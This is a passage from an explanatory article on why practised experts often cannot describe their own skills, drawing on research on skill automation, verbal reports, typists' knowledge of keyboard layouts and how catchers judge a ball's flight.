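# Loss of verbal access to automatic expert skills

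## How practised skills become automatic

Many people who have practised a skill for years can perform it well but cannot correctly explain how they do it. An experienced driver of a manual car presses the clutch, moves the gear lever and releases the clutch in the middle of a conversation, but may hesitate or get the order wrong when a passenger asks for the movements one by one. The same driver could probably list them when learning to drive. In *Changing gears*, part of the syllabus of New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), learners must describe and explain the gear pattern accurately with the engine off before they practise changing gear on the road, smoothly and without looking at the lever.

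Verbal access to a skill is the ability to state correctly the knowledge or steps that produce one's performance. Anyone who teaches a skill, learns from an expert or has to correct a habitual technique has reason to care whether practice takes this access away and whether trying to regain it does harm.

### Kinds of knowledge and memory

Psychologists use the term declarative knowledge for facts or rules that a person knows and can state, such as "third gear is forward of neutral." People show procedural knowledge by doing something, such as shifting into third gear, and they may not be able to state what they know. A person can have both kinds of knowledge about the same thing.

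A process is automatic when it runs with little attention and without step-by-step control. Researchers usually test for this by adding a second task and checking whether performance gets worse. *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (Beilock, Carr and colleagues, 2002) describes several such experiments. Allport, Antonis and Reynolds (1972) had skilled pianists play unfamiliar music at sight while repeating aloud a stream of words they heard, and their playing did not suffer significantly. Leavitt (1979) had ice hockey players steer a puck through a slalom course while naming shapes on a screen. The experienced players managed both, but the novices' skating and puck handling became markedly worse. Beilock and colleagues consider the hockey result flawed because novices often look down at the puck, and they may have struggled simply because both tasks required them to look.

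Novices driving manual cars through a busy town centre detect fewer road signs than novices driving automatics, but this difference disappears among experienced drivers. This fits the idea that changing gear stops taking attention with practice, although novices may also miss signs because they look away from the road to find the gear lever.

What a person can say about a performance depends on two kinds of memory. Working memory holds the small amount of information someone is using at the moment, such as the digit to carry in a sum. Episodic memory is memory for particular events, such as stalling at a junction this morning. People draw on working memory to describe an action while doing it, and largely on episodic memory to describe it afterwards. When neither holds the answer, they can still use general knowledge, such as how drivers change gear, but this may not match what they have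 just done.

### Three stages of practice

The psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1964, and again with Michael Posner in a 1967 book, that learners pass through three stages. John Anderson, who built the most explicit theory of how skills become automatic, summarises the stages in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982). In the cognitive stage, the learner has a rough understanding that is just good enough to produce the behaviour, and often rehearses the instructions in words. In the associative stage, the learner finds and removes errors, performance becomes smoother, and the verbal rehearsal stops. In the autonomous stage, performance keeps improving gradually, often with no clear end. Wulf's *Learning process when acquiring motor skills similar for all individuals* applies the scheme to movements that differ widely in type and complexity.

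According to the 2024 review *What Does It Take to Play the Piano?*, most later models also have three stages, though with very different labels, and a few have four or five. Researchers still use the scheme to interpret training results. In *From stiffness to automaticity* (2026), older adults who trained at juggling for four weeks learned a new and effective way of controlling their posture. The study places them in the associative stage because this control still required attention, which suggests that a skill can become effective before it becomes automatic.

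The stages describe how learners stop talking themselves through a skill, but they don't explain why. Anderson remarked that such observations had so far "defied systematic theoretical analysis", and his own theory was an attempt to provide one.

### How separate rules merge into one

Anderson models a skill as a set of if–then rules, which he calls productions. A rule applies when the information active in working memory matches its "if" part, and its "then" part is a step of thought or action. Before forming rules for a new skill, a beginner relies on facts about it from instruction and on general procedures for using facts, such as working through a list of methods until one succeeds. Anderson compares the facts to a computer program that an interpreter reads as data.

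Working from remembered facts is flexible. It is also safe, because a learner can disregard a fact that turns out to be wrong, whereas a faulty rule controls behaviour directly. But it is slow, because the learner has to retrieve each fact from long-term memory and keep it in mind while using it. Anderson saw students forget intermediate results and work them out again.

In later work on skill, proceduralization commonly means the change through practice from following stated rules to running a procedure directly. Anderson calls this whole change knowledge compilation and divides it into two processes. Composition joins rules that regularly follow one another into a single rule with the same effect. Proceduralization, in his narrower sense, writes a fact into the rule itself so that it no longer has to be looked up.

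The gear change shows how this would work. Suppose a learner in second gear wants third, and has got as far as three rules:

1. IF the goal is to change up and the clutch pedal is up, THEN ease off the accelerator and press the clutch down.
2. IF the goal is to change up, the clutch is down, and the next gear lies in a certain place, THEN move the lever to that place.
3. IF the goal is to change up and the lever is in the new gear, THEN bring the clutch up and press the accelerator.

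Two intermediate results pass through working memory here, "the clutch is down" and "the lever is in third", because each has to be there before the next rule can apply. The learner also has to recall where third gear lies. With repetition, composition joins rules 1 and 2 into a rule that presses the clutch and moves the lever in one go. No separate rule now waits for the news that the clutch is down, so the driver need not register it. A further round takes in rule 3. Meanwhile the position of third gear, which has been the same every time, becomes part of the action. The result is one rule:

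IF the goal is to change from second to third, THEN ease off the accelerator, press the clutch, push the lever forward through neutral into third, bring the clutch up and press the accelerator.

When the rules merge, only the goal is left in the "if" part. In Anderson's example, two rules that can dial any telephone number, digit by digit, become one that dials 432-2815 whenever the goal is to call Mary. The new rule is faster and leaves room in working memory for another task, but it is less general. It is useless for calling anybody else, just as a driver's merged rule is useless in a car whose gears are laid out differently.

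In this theory, working memory limits how far rules can merge. All the conditions in a rule's "if" part must be active in working memory at once, so a rule with more conditions than it can hold never applies and cannot merge any further.

Anderson developed the theory using geometry proofs and similar mental tasks. A gear change also depends on timing and the feel of the clutch, which the three rules leave out. Beilock and colleagues, among others, apply the idea to movement. In their account, a beginner holds the parts of a skill in working memory and attends to them one by one, and practice produces procedural knowledge that operates largely outside working memory.

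### Why there should be less to report

If the rules merge in this way, the practised driver has less to report. A learner who talks while changing gear can mention that the clutch is down, or that third is forward, because those items are in working memory at that moment. After the rules merge, those items no longer appear there, and the driver can report only the goal of reaching third gear and the outcome. A report given afterwards should also lack detail, since people are unlikely to form an episodic memory of a step they did not attend to.

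Anderson recorded this change in a student who was thinking aloud while solving geometry exercises. The exercises called for the side-angle-side postulate, the rule that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem, the student paused repeatedly, reread the postulate, recited parts of it and identified the sides and the angle one at a time. Four problems later, the student needed only a couple of sentences, began with "Right off the top of my head", and named the postulate almost at once without reciting it. Anderson concluded that the student was no longer bringing the statement of the postulate into working memory.

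The example is vivid, but it involves only one student, and the conclusion that the student did not think of the postulate rests on the student's silence. The student may have recalled it too quickly to bother saying it. The argument also risks being circular if the fading of speech is both the evidence for merging and what merging is supposed to explain.

Evidence that does not depend on what people say is therefore more useful. In one standard task, a person memorises a short list of items and then decides whether a new item was on it. Decisions take longer when the list is longer, but Briggs and Blaha (1969) showed that practice can reduce this delay. Anderson notes that repeated use of the same list is enough to produce this reduction. He explains it by rules specific to each item ("if it is a J, say yes"), so people no longer need to keep the list in mind, though he grants that other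 explanations exist. Work by Fisk and Schneider (1984), described by Beilock and colleagues, bears more directly on what people can later report. They trained people to search displays of words for members of a category. As people got better at searching, they became worse at recognising the words they had looked through.

Research on skilled finger movements offers similar but less clear evidence. *C-SMB 2.0* (Verwey, 2023) reviews more than 25 years of research using a task Verwey designed to study why learning to drive lowers mental workload. Participants practise two fixed series of six or seven key presses, typically about 500 times each. At first they react to a separate signal for each key. Eventually they produce the series in segments of about four presses, sometimes with less than a tenth of a second between keys, and many are still not fully aware of the order in which they press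 them. But participants learned by following signals and did not need to be told the order. Some may never have been able to put it into words, in which case practice did not cause them to lose that ability.

Anderson stresses that forming a merged rule does not erase the stated knowledge it came from, which is another reason to be careful with the word "loss". A few people do seem to know a telephone number only by dialling it, but he suspects they forgot the number because they stopped using it as a fact. On this view, a driving instructor who recites the steps every day should remember them indefinitely while changing gear as automatically as anyone. The steps the instructor recites could still come to differ from what the instructor does, because the stated steps and the merged rule are now separate pieces of knowledge.

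Merging is not the only account of automatic performance. In Gordon Logan's theory, which a 2019 paper, *Differential Involvement of Three Brain Regions during Mouse Skill Learning*, contrasts with the stage models, stored memories of earlier occasions race to supply the response. Practice adds memories to the race, so the response comes sooner. The practised person then skips the steps altogether, so here too there would be little to report about them. That prediction is less secure if, as another view holds, the component steps stay the same and use working memory as before, but run faster. Intermediate results would then still be available, however briefly, for a person to notice.

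Even for gear changing, a popular example of an automatic skill, Groeger and Clegg's 1996 conference paper *Automaticity and driving* found little support for at least two specific theories of automaticity in driving. They analysed gear changes recorded under actual driving conditions. Changing up and changing down differed in how much they varied. The two components within a gear change were correlated, but neither was related to variation in the time the whole change took, which one would not expect if the sequence ran as a single unit. The merged rule is best taken as a model of how steps could drop out of working memory, and the driver as an illustration.

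### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers on expert skill often treat the following claims as one:

- Experts cannot report the basis of their skill.
- Describing the skill in words harms it.
- Attending to the steps of the skill while performing harms it.

An expert may be unable to describe a skill, may perform it worse after describing it, or may perform it worse while concentrating on the movements, and each of these could happen without the others. One driver might be unable to list the movements of a gear change but change gear no worse after trying. Another might list them perfectly and then change gear badly for the next few minutes, because the description focused on the parts that are easy to put into words and left out the feel of the clutch. A third might describe the movements accurately and without harm, yet stall the car when concentrating silently on the left foot.

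These three questions also call for different experiments. To test whether experts can report the basis of their skill, researchers have to compare what experts say with a measurement of what they do. To test whether describing a skill harms performance, they need to compare people who have just put the skill into words with people who spent the same time on something else. To test the effect of attention, they compare how people perform when they attend to the steps with how they perform when they attend to something else.

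Anderson's theory gives a reason why experts would have little to say about the intermediate steps of a skill, but no obvious reason why describing them would harm performance. Beilock and colleagues treat the claim that attention disrupts a practised skill as stronger than the claim that the skill can run without attention. A driver who does not need to think about the clutch may still be able to think about it without driving worse. The stronger claim needs a further assumption, for instance that attention breaks the merged routine back into separate parts, which the performer must then run one at a time.

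## Different reasons why a skill cannot be described

A driver may be unable to explain a gear change for at least five different reasons. These look the same to a passenger who asks, but only some involve any loss, and each needs a different check.

The knowledge behind a skill may never have been in words. People follow the grammar of their first language without learning it as a set of rules, and few apart from linguists can state those rules, as Shanks and St. John (1994) point out in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*. Researchers can check for this by questioning people while they are still learning. If people cannot state the rule even as beginners, practice did not cause their inability to state it later.

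A person may also be unable to describe a skill because they have forgotten knowledge they could once state. Anderson suspected this of people who can recall a telephone number only by dialling it. An old notebook, or a teacher who heard the learner recite the steps, can show that the learner was once able to describe them.

Sometimes an expert can still state a rule but no longer follows it. Suppose a driving instructor tells every pupil to press the clutch all the way down before touching the gear lever, but a camera in her own car shows her moving the lever while the pedal is still going down. She answers questions fluently, so an interview would not reveal the mismatch. To find it, someone has to compare what she says with a recording of what she does.

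In other cases the expert performed the steps but has no memory of them. A driver arriving home may be unable to say whether he changed down at the last roundabout, though he can explain how to change down. If a passenger had asked him just after the roundabout, he might have known. If he could not have answered even then, he probably never attended to the movement.

Finally, the person may have the knowledge but lack the words for it, or the question may be poor. A driver who shifts to a higher gear by the sound of the engine may have no word for that sound, but she could imitate it or pick it out from recordings. If people can show the knowledge by answering in another way, the first question was at fault.

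One driver can be in several of these situations at once, having forgotten one part of the gear change and never put another into words. Forgetting is the only one of the five that removes knowledge the person could once state. The instructor with the outdated rule can still state it, but it no longer describes what she does.

### What people can report while they act

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) model what people can report. Whatever a person has just attended to stays briefly in short-term memory, which serves as working memory in this model and holds perhaps four familiar items. People can report these items directly. Some of the items also enter long-term memory, where the person may or may not find them later. People have no memory of what they never attended to, so they can only infer what probably happened.

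Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head may at different moments hold the 3 to carry and the intermediate product 315, and can report both. Someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves 7 from long-term memory, so there is no intermediate result to report. Practice makes other tasks more like adding 3 and 4, so Ericsson and Simon, like Anderson, expect an expert to have fewer intermediate results to report.

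The model also covers what speaking does to the task. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization:

- Level 1: people say aloud what is already in their minds as words, such as "carry three."
- Level 2: people put into words something they were attending to in another form, such as the position of a puzzle piece.
- Level 3: people select, infer or explain, which can make them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. Drivers do this when a researcher asks them to report every traffic hazard they see.

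Level 1 should leave the task unchanged, Level 2 should at most slow it down, and Level 3 can change how people do it. A think-aloud report, in which people speak their thoughts during a task without explaining or justifying them, belongs to the first two levels. The 1993 edition of Ericsson and Simon's *Protocol Analysis* keeps this division, and their *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998) again contrasts thinking aloud with describing or explaining one's thinking.

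Several of the experiments they review fit these predictions. Karpf (1973) had 40 people think aloud while working out which feature of a pair of letters mattered, such as size or colour, and 20 people do the same in silence. Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith (1962) instead had people justify each move while solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move disks between pegs. Giving reasons led people to use fewer moves and to do better on a harder version afterwards. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey (1971), giving the reasons silently helped as much as giving them aloud, so the improvement came from searching for reasons.

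A much larger recent test found that people did only slightly worse when thinking aloud. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, had 640 people think aloud while combining four numbers to make 24, and compared them with 60 people who were not asked to. On the same problems, those thinking aloud solved 49% and the others 53%, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also took longer, averaging 125 seconds against 118. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking did not change how people reasoned. But the silent group was so small that thinking aloud could still slightly reduce accuracy.

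These tasks are puzzles, and most of the people solving them were not experts. For a highly practised task, Ericsson and Simon expect think-aloud reports to be incomplete but not to disrupt performance. A passenger who asks a driver how she changes gear is requesting a different kind of report, which they call Level 3. The driver has to watch her own hands and feet to answer while driving, and if she answers later, she may rely on general knowledge of how people drive.

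The wording of the question matters too. If the passenger asks "Do you listen to the engine?" and the driver says yes, she may simply be agreeing with a sensible suggestion. An unprompted remark about the engine noise just before she changed up a gear would be better evidence that she listens to it.

### Plausible answers that are wrong

People often answer even when they have nothing to report. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that when people explain why they did something, they may choose a cause that seems plausible, as an onlooker would, rather than consult any memory of what went on in their minds.

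An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tests this directly. Women read a long file on a woman applying to work as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said that she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then rated how much each factor had influenced each judgement. A separate group of observers never saw the file and answered only general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

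Comparing readers who had encountered a factor with readers who had not gave its actual average effect. The table shows how closely the readers' reports matched the actual effects and how closely they matched the observers' guesses, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
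| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, where it is common knowledge that academic success counts, and the observers were just as accurate there. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were applying the same everyday theories. They propose that researchers credit people with awareness only when their reports are more accurate than an outsider's guess.

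The experiment does not show that any particular reader was wrong about herself. Each woman read only one version of the file, so nobody knows how she would have judged the applicant without the spilled coffee. The correlations also compare group averages across only five factors. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that readers did have access to their mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people might do better if a researcher interrupted them during a judgement or trained them to attend to it.

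Ericsson and Simon accept that people give such wrong answers, but attribute them to the questions. People who never attended to an influence have no memory of it and have to guess. In the crisis-centre experiment, a reader could hardly have attended to the influence of the coffee, because that influence is the difference between the judgement she made and the one she would have made without it. She could still have remembered thinking that the applicant seemed clumsy. Wrong answers about causes therefore don't show that people cannot report the thoughts they had.

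*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar objection to another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, in which they asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. According to the 2025 article, the study tests whether people know what caused their decision, whereas introspection concerns the deciding itself. A driver may likewise know that she decided to change to a lower gear before a bend without knowing which sight or sound prompted her.

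Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders is still useful for studying skill. If a passenger who has never driven describes a gear change as accurately as the driver does, the driver's description is no evidence that she has access to her own movements.

The title of Nisbett and Wilson's paper reverses the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell." As they explain it, people can perform skilled activities without being able to describe what they are doing, and make fine distinctions without being able to say what they base them on. This is true of the speaker who never learned grammar as rules, the driver who has forgotten the steps, and the driver with no word for the engine's sound. The man who cannot remember the roundabout is a doubtful case, since he can explain how to change down and lacks only a memory of doing it. The instructor with the outdated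 rule knows more than she tells, but she also tells her pupils something untrue about her own driving, which is closer to Nisbett and Wilson's version.

Polanyi's remark describes a gap between doing and telling that can have several causes. To show that some knowledge can never be put into words, researchers would have to try better questions, a richer vocabulary and reports made on the spot, and find that all of them fail.

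### Whether the question was a fair test

Researchers who call knowledge unconscious must rule out the possibility that they asked about it badly. By Shanks and St. John's argument, the question must be about the information that drives the performance, and it must be as sensitive to that information as the measure of performance is.

Experiments on artificial grammars often fail the first test. People study strings of letters that follow hidden rules. They can then judge, more accurately than chance, whether new strings follow the rules, but they cannot state the rules. Shanks and St. John reply that these people have often learned no rules and instead remember whole strings or fragments, such as two letters that kept appearing together. They could not describe rules they had not learned, but they might have been able to answer a question about fragments.

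People may also seem unable to describe a skill because questions are less sensitive than measures of performance. A computer can add up tiny gains in speed over hundreds of key presses, but people answer an open question such as "What was the order?" only with what they feel sure enough to say. Some of Verwey's participants were not fully aware of the order of their own key presses, but they might have done better if they had only had to choose between two possible orders.

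Shanks and St. John reviewed research on conditioning, artificial grammars, reaction times and other kinds of learning, and concluded that none of it satisfactorily established unconscious learning. They treat one study, by Hayes and Broadbent (1988), as a more serious challenge because it did not rest only on people's failure to report. Participants tried to make a computer "person" friendly by choosing among 12 attitudes, numbered from very unfriendly to loving. In one version the computer's reply depended on the participant's latest choice:

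reply = latest choice − 2 + r

Here r was −1, 0 or 1 at random. In the other version, the reply depended on the choice before that:

reply = previous choice − 2 + r

People learned both versions, but described only the first accurately. Hayes and Broadbent then changed the −2 to +2. This disrupted performance more in the previous-choice version. When participants also had to produce random letters or digits, the change disrupted performance more in the latest-choice version. This pattern suggested two learning systems, only one of which needs working memory. But Green and Shanks (1993) could not reproduce the pattern. In their experiments, the change affected performance about equally in both versions, with or without the extra task.

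The two tests are hard, perhaps impossible, to satisfy. Reber (2013) traces the long dispute to defining this kind of memory by what is absent, such as awareness. Nobody can prove that awareness is absent, because a better question might always uncover some. Researchers can establish that people failed to answer particular questions, but this doesn't prove that they had no conscious knowledge.

### Whether being unable to say it means not knowing it

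A driver's failure to say how she changes gear shows that she does not know it as a fact only if two premises are true: she really cannot say it, and anyone who knows a fact can say it.

The first premise is less simple than it looks, even when the expert is asked a fair question. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) gives the example of a punch-drunk boxer who is expert at fighting left-handers but cannot describe how he does it. He can still swing his fists and say "this is how you fight a southpaw." If that counts as describing the skill, many skills that supposedly cannot be described can be. If it doesn't, some ordinary factual knowledge cannot be described either, since someone who sees only the edge of a mysterious object knows that this object is partly hidden but cannot put the fact into words without "this" or "that."

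The second premise is weaker. Stanley and Krakauer see no reason why someone must be able to state a fact in order to know it. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's observation that explaining is itself a skill, so the best performer may not be the best teacher. They also cite Wittgenstein's remark that it is surprising if someone knows the height of Mont Blanc and cannot say it, but not if someone knows how a clarinet sounds and cannot say that. A driver who cannot state the steps lacks declarative knowledge of them by definition, but she may still have factual knowledge of them in Stanley and Krakauer's wider sense.

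People often conclude further that skill does not depend on facts at all. The best-known evidence is the case of H.M., a patient who quickly forgot new events after brain surgery. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he had no memory of having done it before. But Stanley and Krakauer point out that he also received spoken instructions each day. Roy and Park (2010) taught amnesic patients to use unfamiliar tools, and the patients' movements improved from day to day only when they heard again what the tool was and how to use it.

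Stanley and Krakauer therefore divide skill into knowledge of what to do, including how to begin and which action suits the situation, and motor acuity, the gain in smoothness and consistency that comes with practice. They accept that motor acuity may require no factual knowledge, so their conclusion is narrower than the title of their article suggests. An archer needs to know that she starts by fitting an arrow to the bow, but she can easily say so. Experts usually struggle to describe the fine control of the movement, and the instructions given to amnesic patients do not show that facts guide that control.

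The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compares rules to the training wheels on a child's bicycle. Once the cyclist takes them off, nobody supposes that they are still there but invisible. Stanley and Krakauer disagree, arguing that experts keep using knowledge as they play, as when a tennis player switches to a drop shot because of where the opponent is standing. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, supports them. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, object that saying skill depends on knowledge already treats the two as separate things and ranks one above the other.

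Even if Dreyfus is right about the movements themselves, an expert's inability to describe one part of a skill is little evidence that she can't describe the rest. A driver who can't usefully describe what her left foot does on the clutch may still be able to say that she changed to a higher gear because the car was going too fast for second.

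## What typists and ball catchers do not know about their own skill

A keyboard has one correct layout, so researchers can score a typist's description of it. They can also measure how fast and accurately the same person types. This makes typing a convenient skill for comparing what experts say with what they do.

### Filling in a blank keyboard

Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, showed skilled typists a blank keyboard and asked them to fill in the letters. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’*, the 100 participants were students and local residents who typed 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy. Yet in 80 seconds they put only about 15 of the 26 letters in the right place. The Dish's *Keyboard Consciousness* (2013) reports that they got 57% right and 22.3% wrong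 and forgot the rest, or about six misplaced letters and five missing ones. Even the score of 15 may overstate what they knew about the keyboard, because the layout's name, QWERTY, gives the first six letters of the top row.

Recalling a whole layout against the clock is hard, so the researchers also tried easier questions. In a second experiment, they highlighted one key on a blank keyboard and asked which letter belonged there. Typists answered correctly about 55% of the time on the first try. Another published figure for cued recall is 79%, which may include later tries. A third experiment asked typists only to recognize the right answer. Snyder and colleagues concluded from all three experiments that typists' explicit knowledge of the layout is incomplete and inaccurate.

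Typists also struggle to say where keys are relative to each other. Liu, Crump and Logan (2010), in *Do you know where your fingers have been?*, had skilled typists judge the direction from one letter to another. One group imagined the keyboard, a second looked at it, and a third typed the two letters before answering. Those who imagined it were slower and made larger errors than the other two groups. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which typists placed one key relative to another. They misjudged distance as well as angle when they could only imagine the keyboard.

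### Whether typists ever knew the layout

These results look like forgetting. If Anderson's theory applies to typing, a learner starts with facts such as "B is on the bottom row", and practice removes the need to recall them. Typists who no longer use the facts might then forget them. In that case, people who have just learned a keyboard should know its layout better than people who have used it for years.

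Snyder and colleagues tested this by teaching 24 skilled typists the Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the letters differently. The typists worked through a touch-typing tutorial, with about two hours' exposure to the new layout, until they were reasonably proficient. They then filled in a blank keyboard for each layout. They placed only about 17 Dvorak letters correctly, and their scores on the two keyboards did not differ, though they had used QWERTY for about 12 years. Gordon Logan, who supervised the research, told Vanderbilt University that people can't know much about their typing because "we don’t consciously learn how to do it in the first place."

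Someone could learn to type this way because a beginner who can look for a letter on the keyboard needs to know where it is only until they press the key. The researchers suggest that people now pick up typing informally, by trial and error, when they are very young. The 70 typists in a later experiment were about 20 years old on average and had started at about nine. Only 28 of them reported any formal instruction.

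The Dvorak result counts against the simplest account of loss, but it doesn't rule loss out. Seventeen letters is a fair amount to know after two hours, and the typists may have known more halfway through the tutorial. The scores for the two layouts were equal, but knowledge of Dvorak might still have been growing while knowledge of QWERTY had peaked years earlier and declined. Adults who already type well may also learn a second layout differently from how a child learns a first one. To settle this, researchers would have to test the same learners repeatedly, from their first lesson until they type fluently.

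The answer may also depend on when and how a person learned. Logan recalls that one of the first assignments in the typing classes of his boyhood was to memorise the keyboard. Someone who passed such a class and can no longer fill in the layout has lost that knowledge, whereas a student who learned by hunting for letters may never have had it, though both could leave the same keys blank.

### Words in one process, keystrokes in another

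Logan and Crump explain the gap between what typists can do and what they can say about it by dividing typing into two processes, which they call loops. *Typing expertise in a large student population* summarises the theory. An outer loop retrieves the words to be typed, and an inner loop strikes the keys automatically. Novices rely on working memory for every step, from planning a word to finding each key.

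When a typist writes "gear lever", the outer loop supplies the word "gear" as a unit. The inner loop breaks it into four letters, puts them in order and sends a finger to each key. The outer loop has no access to how this happens. If someone asks the typist where G is, the outer loop has to handle the question because it is in words, but the information that guides the finger is in the inner loop.

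Typing speed supports the theory, as do typists' poor descriptions. Skilled typists type real words faster than random strings of letters, as one would expect if one loop passes whole words to the other.

What the inner loop stores is less clear. To find out, researchers had the 70 young typists copy five-letter strings with their hands and the keyboard hidden under a cardboard box. Some strings were English words, some were invented but used letter pairs typical of English, and some were random. Typists pressed the wrong key about 41% of the time for both the words and the invented strings, and 47% for the random ones. With the keyboard in view, they made errors only 5 to 7% of the time.

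Typists did no better with real words than with invented ones, so they don't seem to store key positions as part of the words they type. They made fewer errors on letters common in English, which suggests that they know a key better the more often they have pressed it. Frequency doesn't explain everything, because for nine of the 21 letters compared, they made more errors in random strings than in words. Typists may therefore know many practised movements to and between keys, without having anything like a map of the keyboard.

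That would make a blank keyboard a questionable test. Shanks and St. John require a question to be about the information that drives the performance, and a typist who can move from T to H has not necessarily learned where those keys are on a diagram. The 94% accuracy is also a generous standard, since it came from ordinary typing. With the keyboard hidden, typists missed the right key nearly as often as Snyder's typists failed to place a letter on paper. The two error rates are not strictly comparable, because some typists with hidden keyboards probably started with their hands one key out of place.

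*Explicit and implicit memory for the Qwerty keyboard* (Ianì, Stockner and Mazzoni, 2023) made a fairer comparison by using a blank keyboard for both tasks. Young students first showed where the 21 letters of the Italian alphabet belonged, then typed letters. They located the letters less accurately than they typed them, but the two abilities were related. *Exploring the Discrepancy between Explicit and Implicit Keyboard Memory* (Stockner, Mazzoni and Ianì, 2024) found a gap again when people typed short paragraphs. Typing accuracy differed between paragraphs and single letters, so the size of the gap depends partly on what people type.

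### How people know where a ball will land

Catching a ball is a clearer case of knowledge that was never put into words. Adults tell children to keep their eye on the ball, but nobody tells them how to judge where it will land. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked what people who can catch know about this judgement.

When a ball comes straight towards someone, the useful information is the angle at which they have to look up to see it. If the ball is going to drop short, this angle rises and then falls. If the ball is going to pass overhead, the angle rises faster and faster. If the ball is heading for the person's eyes, the angle keeps rising, but more and more slowly. This last pattern surprises most people, because the ball is falling in the second half of its flight.

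A little algebra shows why it happens. Ignore air resistance, and say that the ball starts at eye height and reaches the eye after *T* seconds. If it approaches at a horizontal speed *v*, then after *t* seconds it is *v*(*T* − *t*) away and ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) above eye level, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The tangent of the angle of gaze is the height divided by the distance:

tan α = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) ÷ *v*(*T* − *t*) = *gt* ÷ 2*v*

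Because the falling height and the shrinking distance cancel out, the tangent of the angle rises at a constant rate until the ball arrives, and the angle itself rises at a decreasing rate. Air resistance complicates the equation, but the angle still rises throughout.

Films of people running to catch a ball show that they keep to this pattern. When running forward, they speed up if the angle starts to fall and slow down if it starts to rise too quickly. They do not need to work out in advance where the ball will land. A simulated neural network that McLeod and Maass (2003) evolved to intercept balls arrived at the same strategy after about 50 generations, without anyone giving it a rule.

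### What catchers say they do

Reed and colleagues first asked 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games how they would know whether to move forward or back. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze. He was a physics graduate student who worked it out on the spot, and he was wrong about how people use it. Some of the others credited "experience". The rest said they watched for the highest point of the ball's flight, and ran forward if it was nearer the thrower and back if it was nearer to them. They can't be catching this way, because fielders set off in the right direction before the ball reaches its highest point, and nothing in their view marks the moment when it does.

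The researchers then explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change for five different throws. The answers were up to 98% accurate for balls that would fall short, go overhead, or reach the catcher low or high. For a ball caught at eye level, accuracy was only 28%. Most students thought the angle would go up and then down. They were just as confident about this as about their correct answers. Those who played for the university or their region did no better than the rest.

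Even the students' correct answers may not have come from experience of catching. Someone who imagines the flight from the side and assumes that the eyes rise and fall with the ball will be right about a ball that falls short but wrong about one that arrives at eye level. Like the readers of the job applicant's file in Nisbett and Wilson's paper, the students could have been applying a theory that happens to be true in some cases.

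In a final experiment, the researchers made the question as easy as they could. Nine students caught balls while thinking about their angle of gaze, and immediately after each throw chose one of seven descriptions of how it had changed. A video camera recorded the actual change. In each student's catch closest to eye level, the angle had risen at a decreasing rate. One student chose that description. Six said the angle had risen and then stayed constant, and two said it had risen and then dropped sharply at the last moment.

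### Whether confident mistakes prove ignorance

Reed and colleagues argue that confident wrong answers undercut the objection that people stay silent when they are unsure. The catchers' theory about the highest point also differs from a driving instructor's outdated rule. The instructor may once have driven by her rule, but a fielder who ran so that the angle of gaze rose and then fell would never have caught a ball.

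The argument is strongest for the two students who reported a drop that had not happened. The six who said "constant" were nearly right, since the angle was rising only slowly by the end of the flight. Reed and colleagues reply that people use changes like these to control their running, so they must be able to detect them. But the movement system could respond to a change too small for the person to notice, in which case the wrong answers would reflect a failure of conscious perception more than of memory or description.

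Average accuracy for balls caught at eye level also rose, from 0.28 when students described an imagined catch to 0.53 when they chose a description after a real one. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that the first question missed some of what people could report. Someone who confidently gives a wrong answer may still have a weak memory of what they did, but rely on a plausible theory instead.

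The evidence that typists are confidently wrong is weaker. They misplaced about six letters each, but they were working under time pressure and may have guessed some of them. They clearly answer better when they can use their hands. In Snyder's second experiment, typists who were allowed to mime typing identified just over 65% of keys on the first try, compared with about 55% for the others. Ianì and colleagues found that a second task that occupied the hands and arms made people worse at recalling where the letters were.

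A typist who mimes a keystroke can find the key by watching where the finger goes, as an onlooker could, but this need not mean that the typist could have stated its location beforehand. Typists can still work out more about their own typing than a test with a blank keyboard and a pencil shows. Even when they mimed the keystrokes, though, they failed to name about a third of the keys on the first try.

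## What expert golfers remember of a putt

Researchers can compare what golfers say about putting in general with what they say about a putt they have just made. This gives them a way to study recall without a correct answer to check it against, such as the real keyboard in studies of typists. If practice takes the steps of a skill out of working memory, expert golfers should have plenty to say about putting in general, from years of lessons and talk, but little to say about a particular putt because they hardly attended to its steps.

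Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr tested this prediction in 2001. Beilock's *When Performance Fails* (2003) reprints their paper, including the exact wording of the questions.

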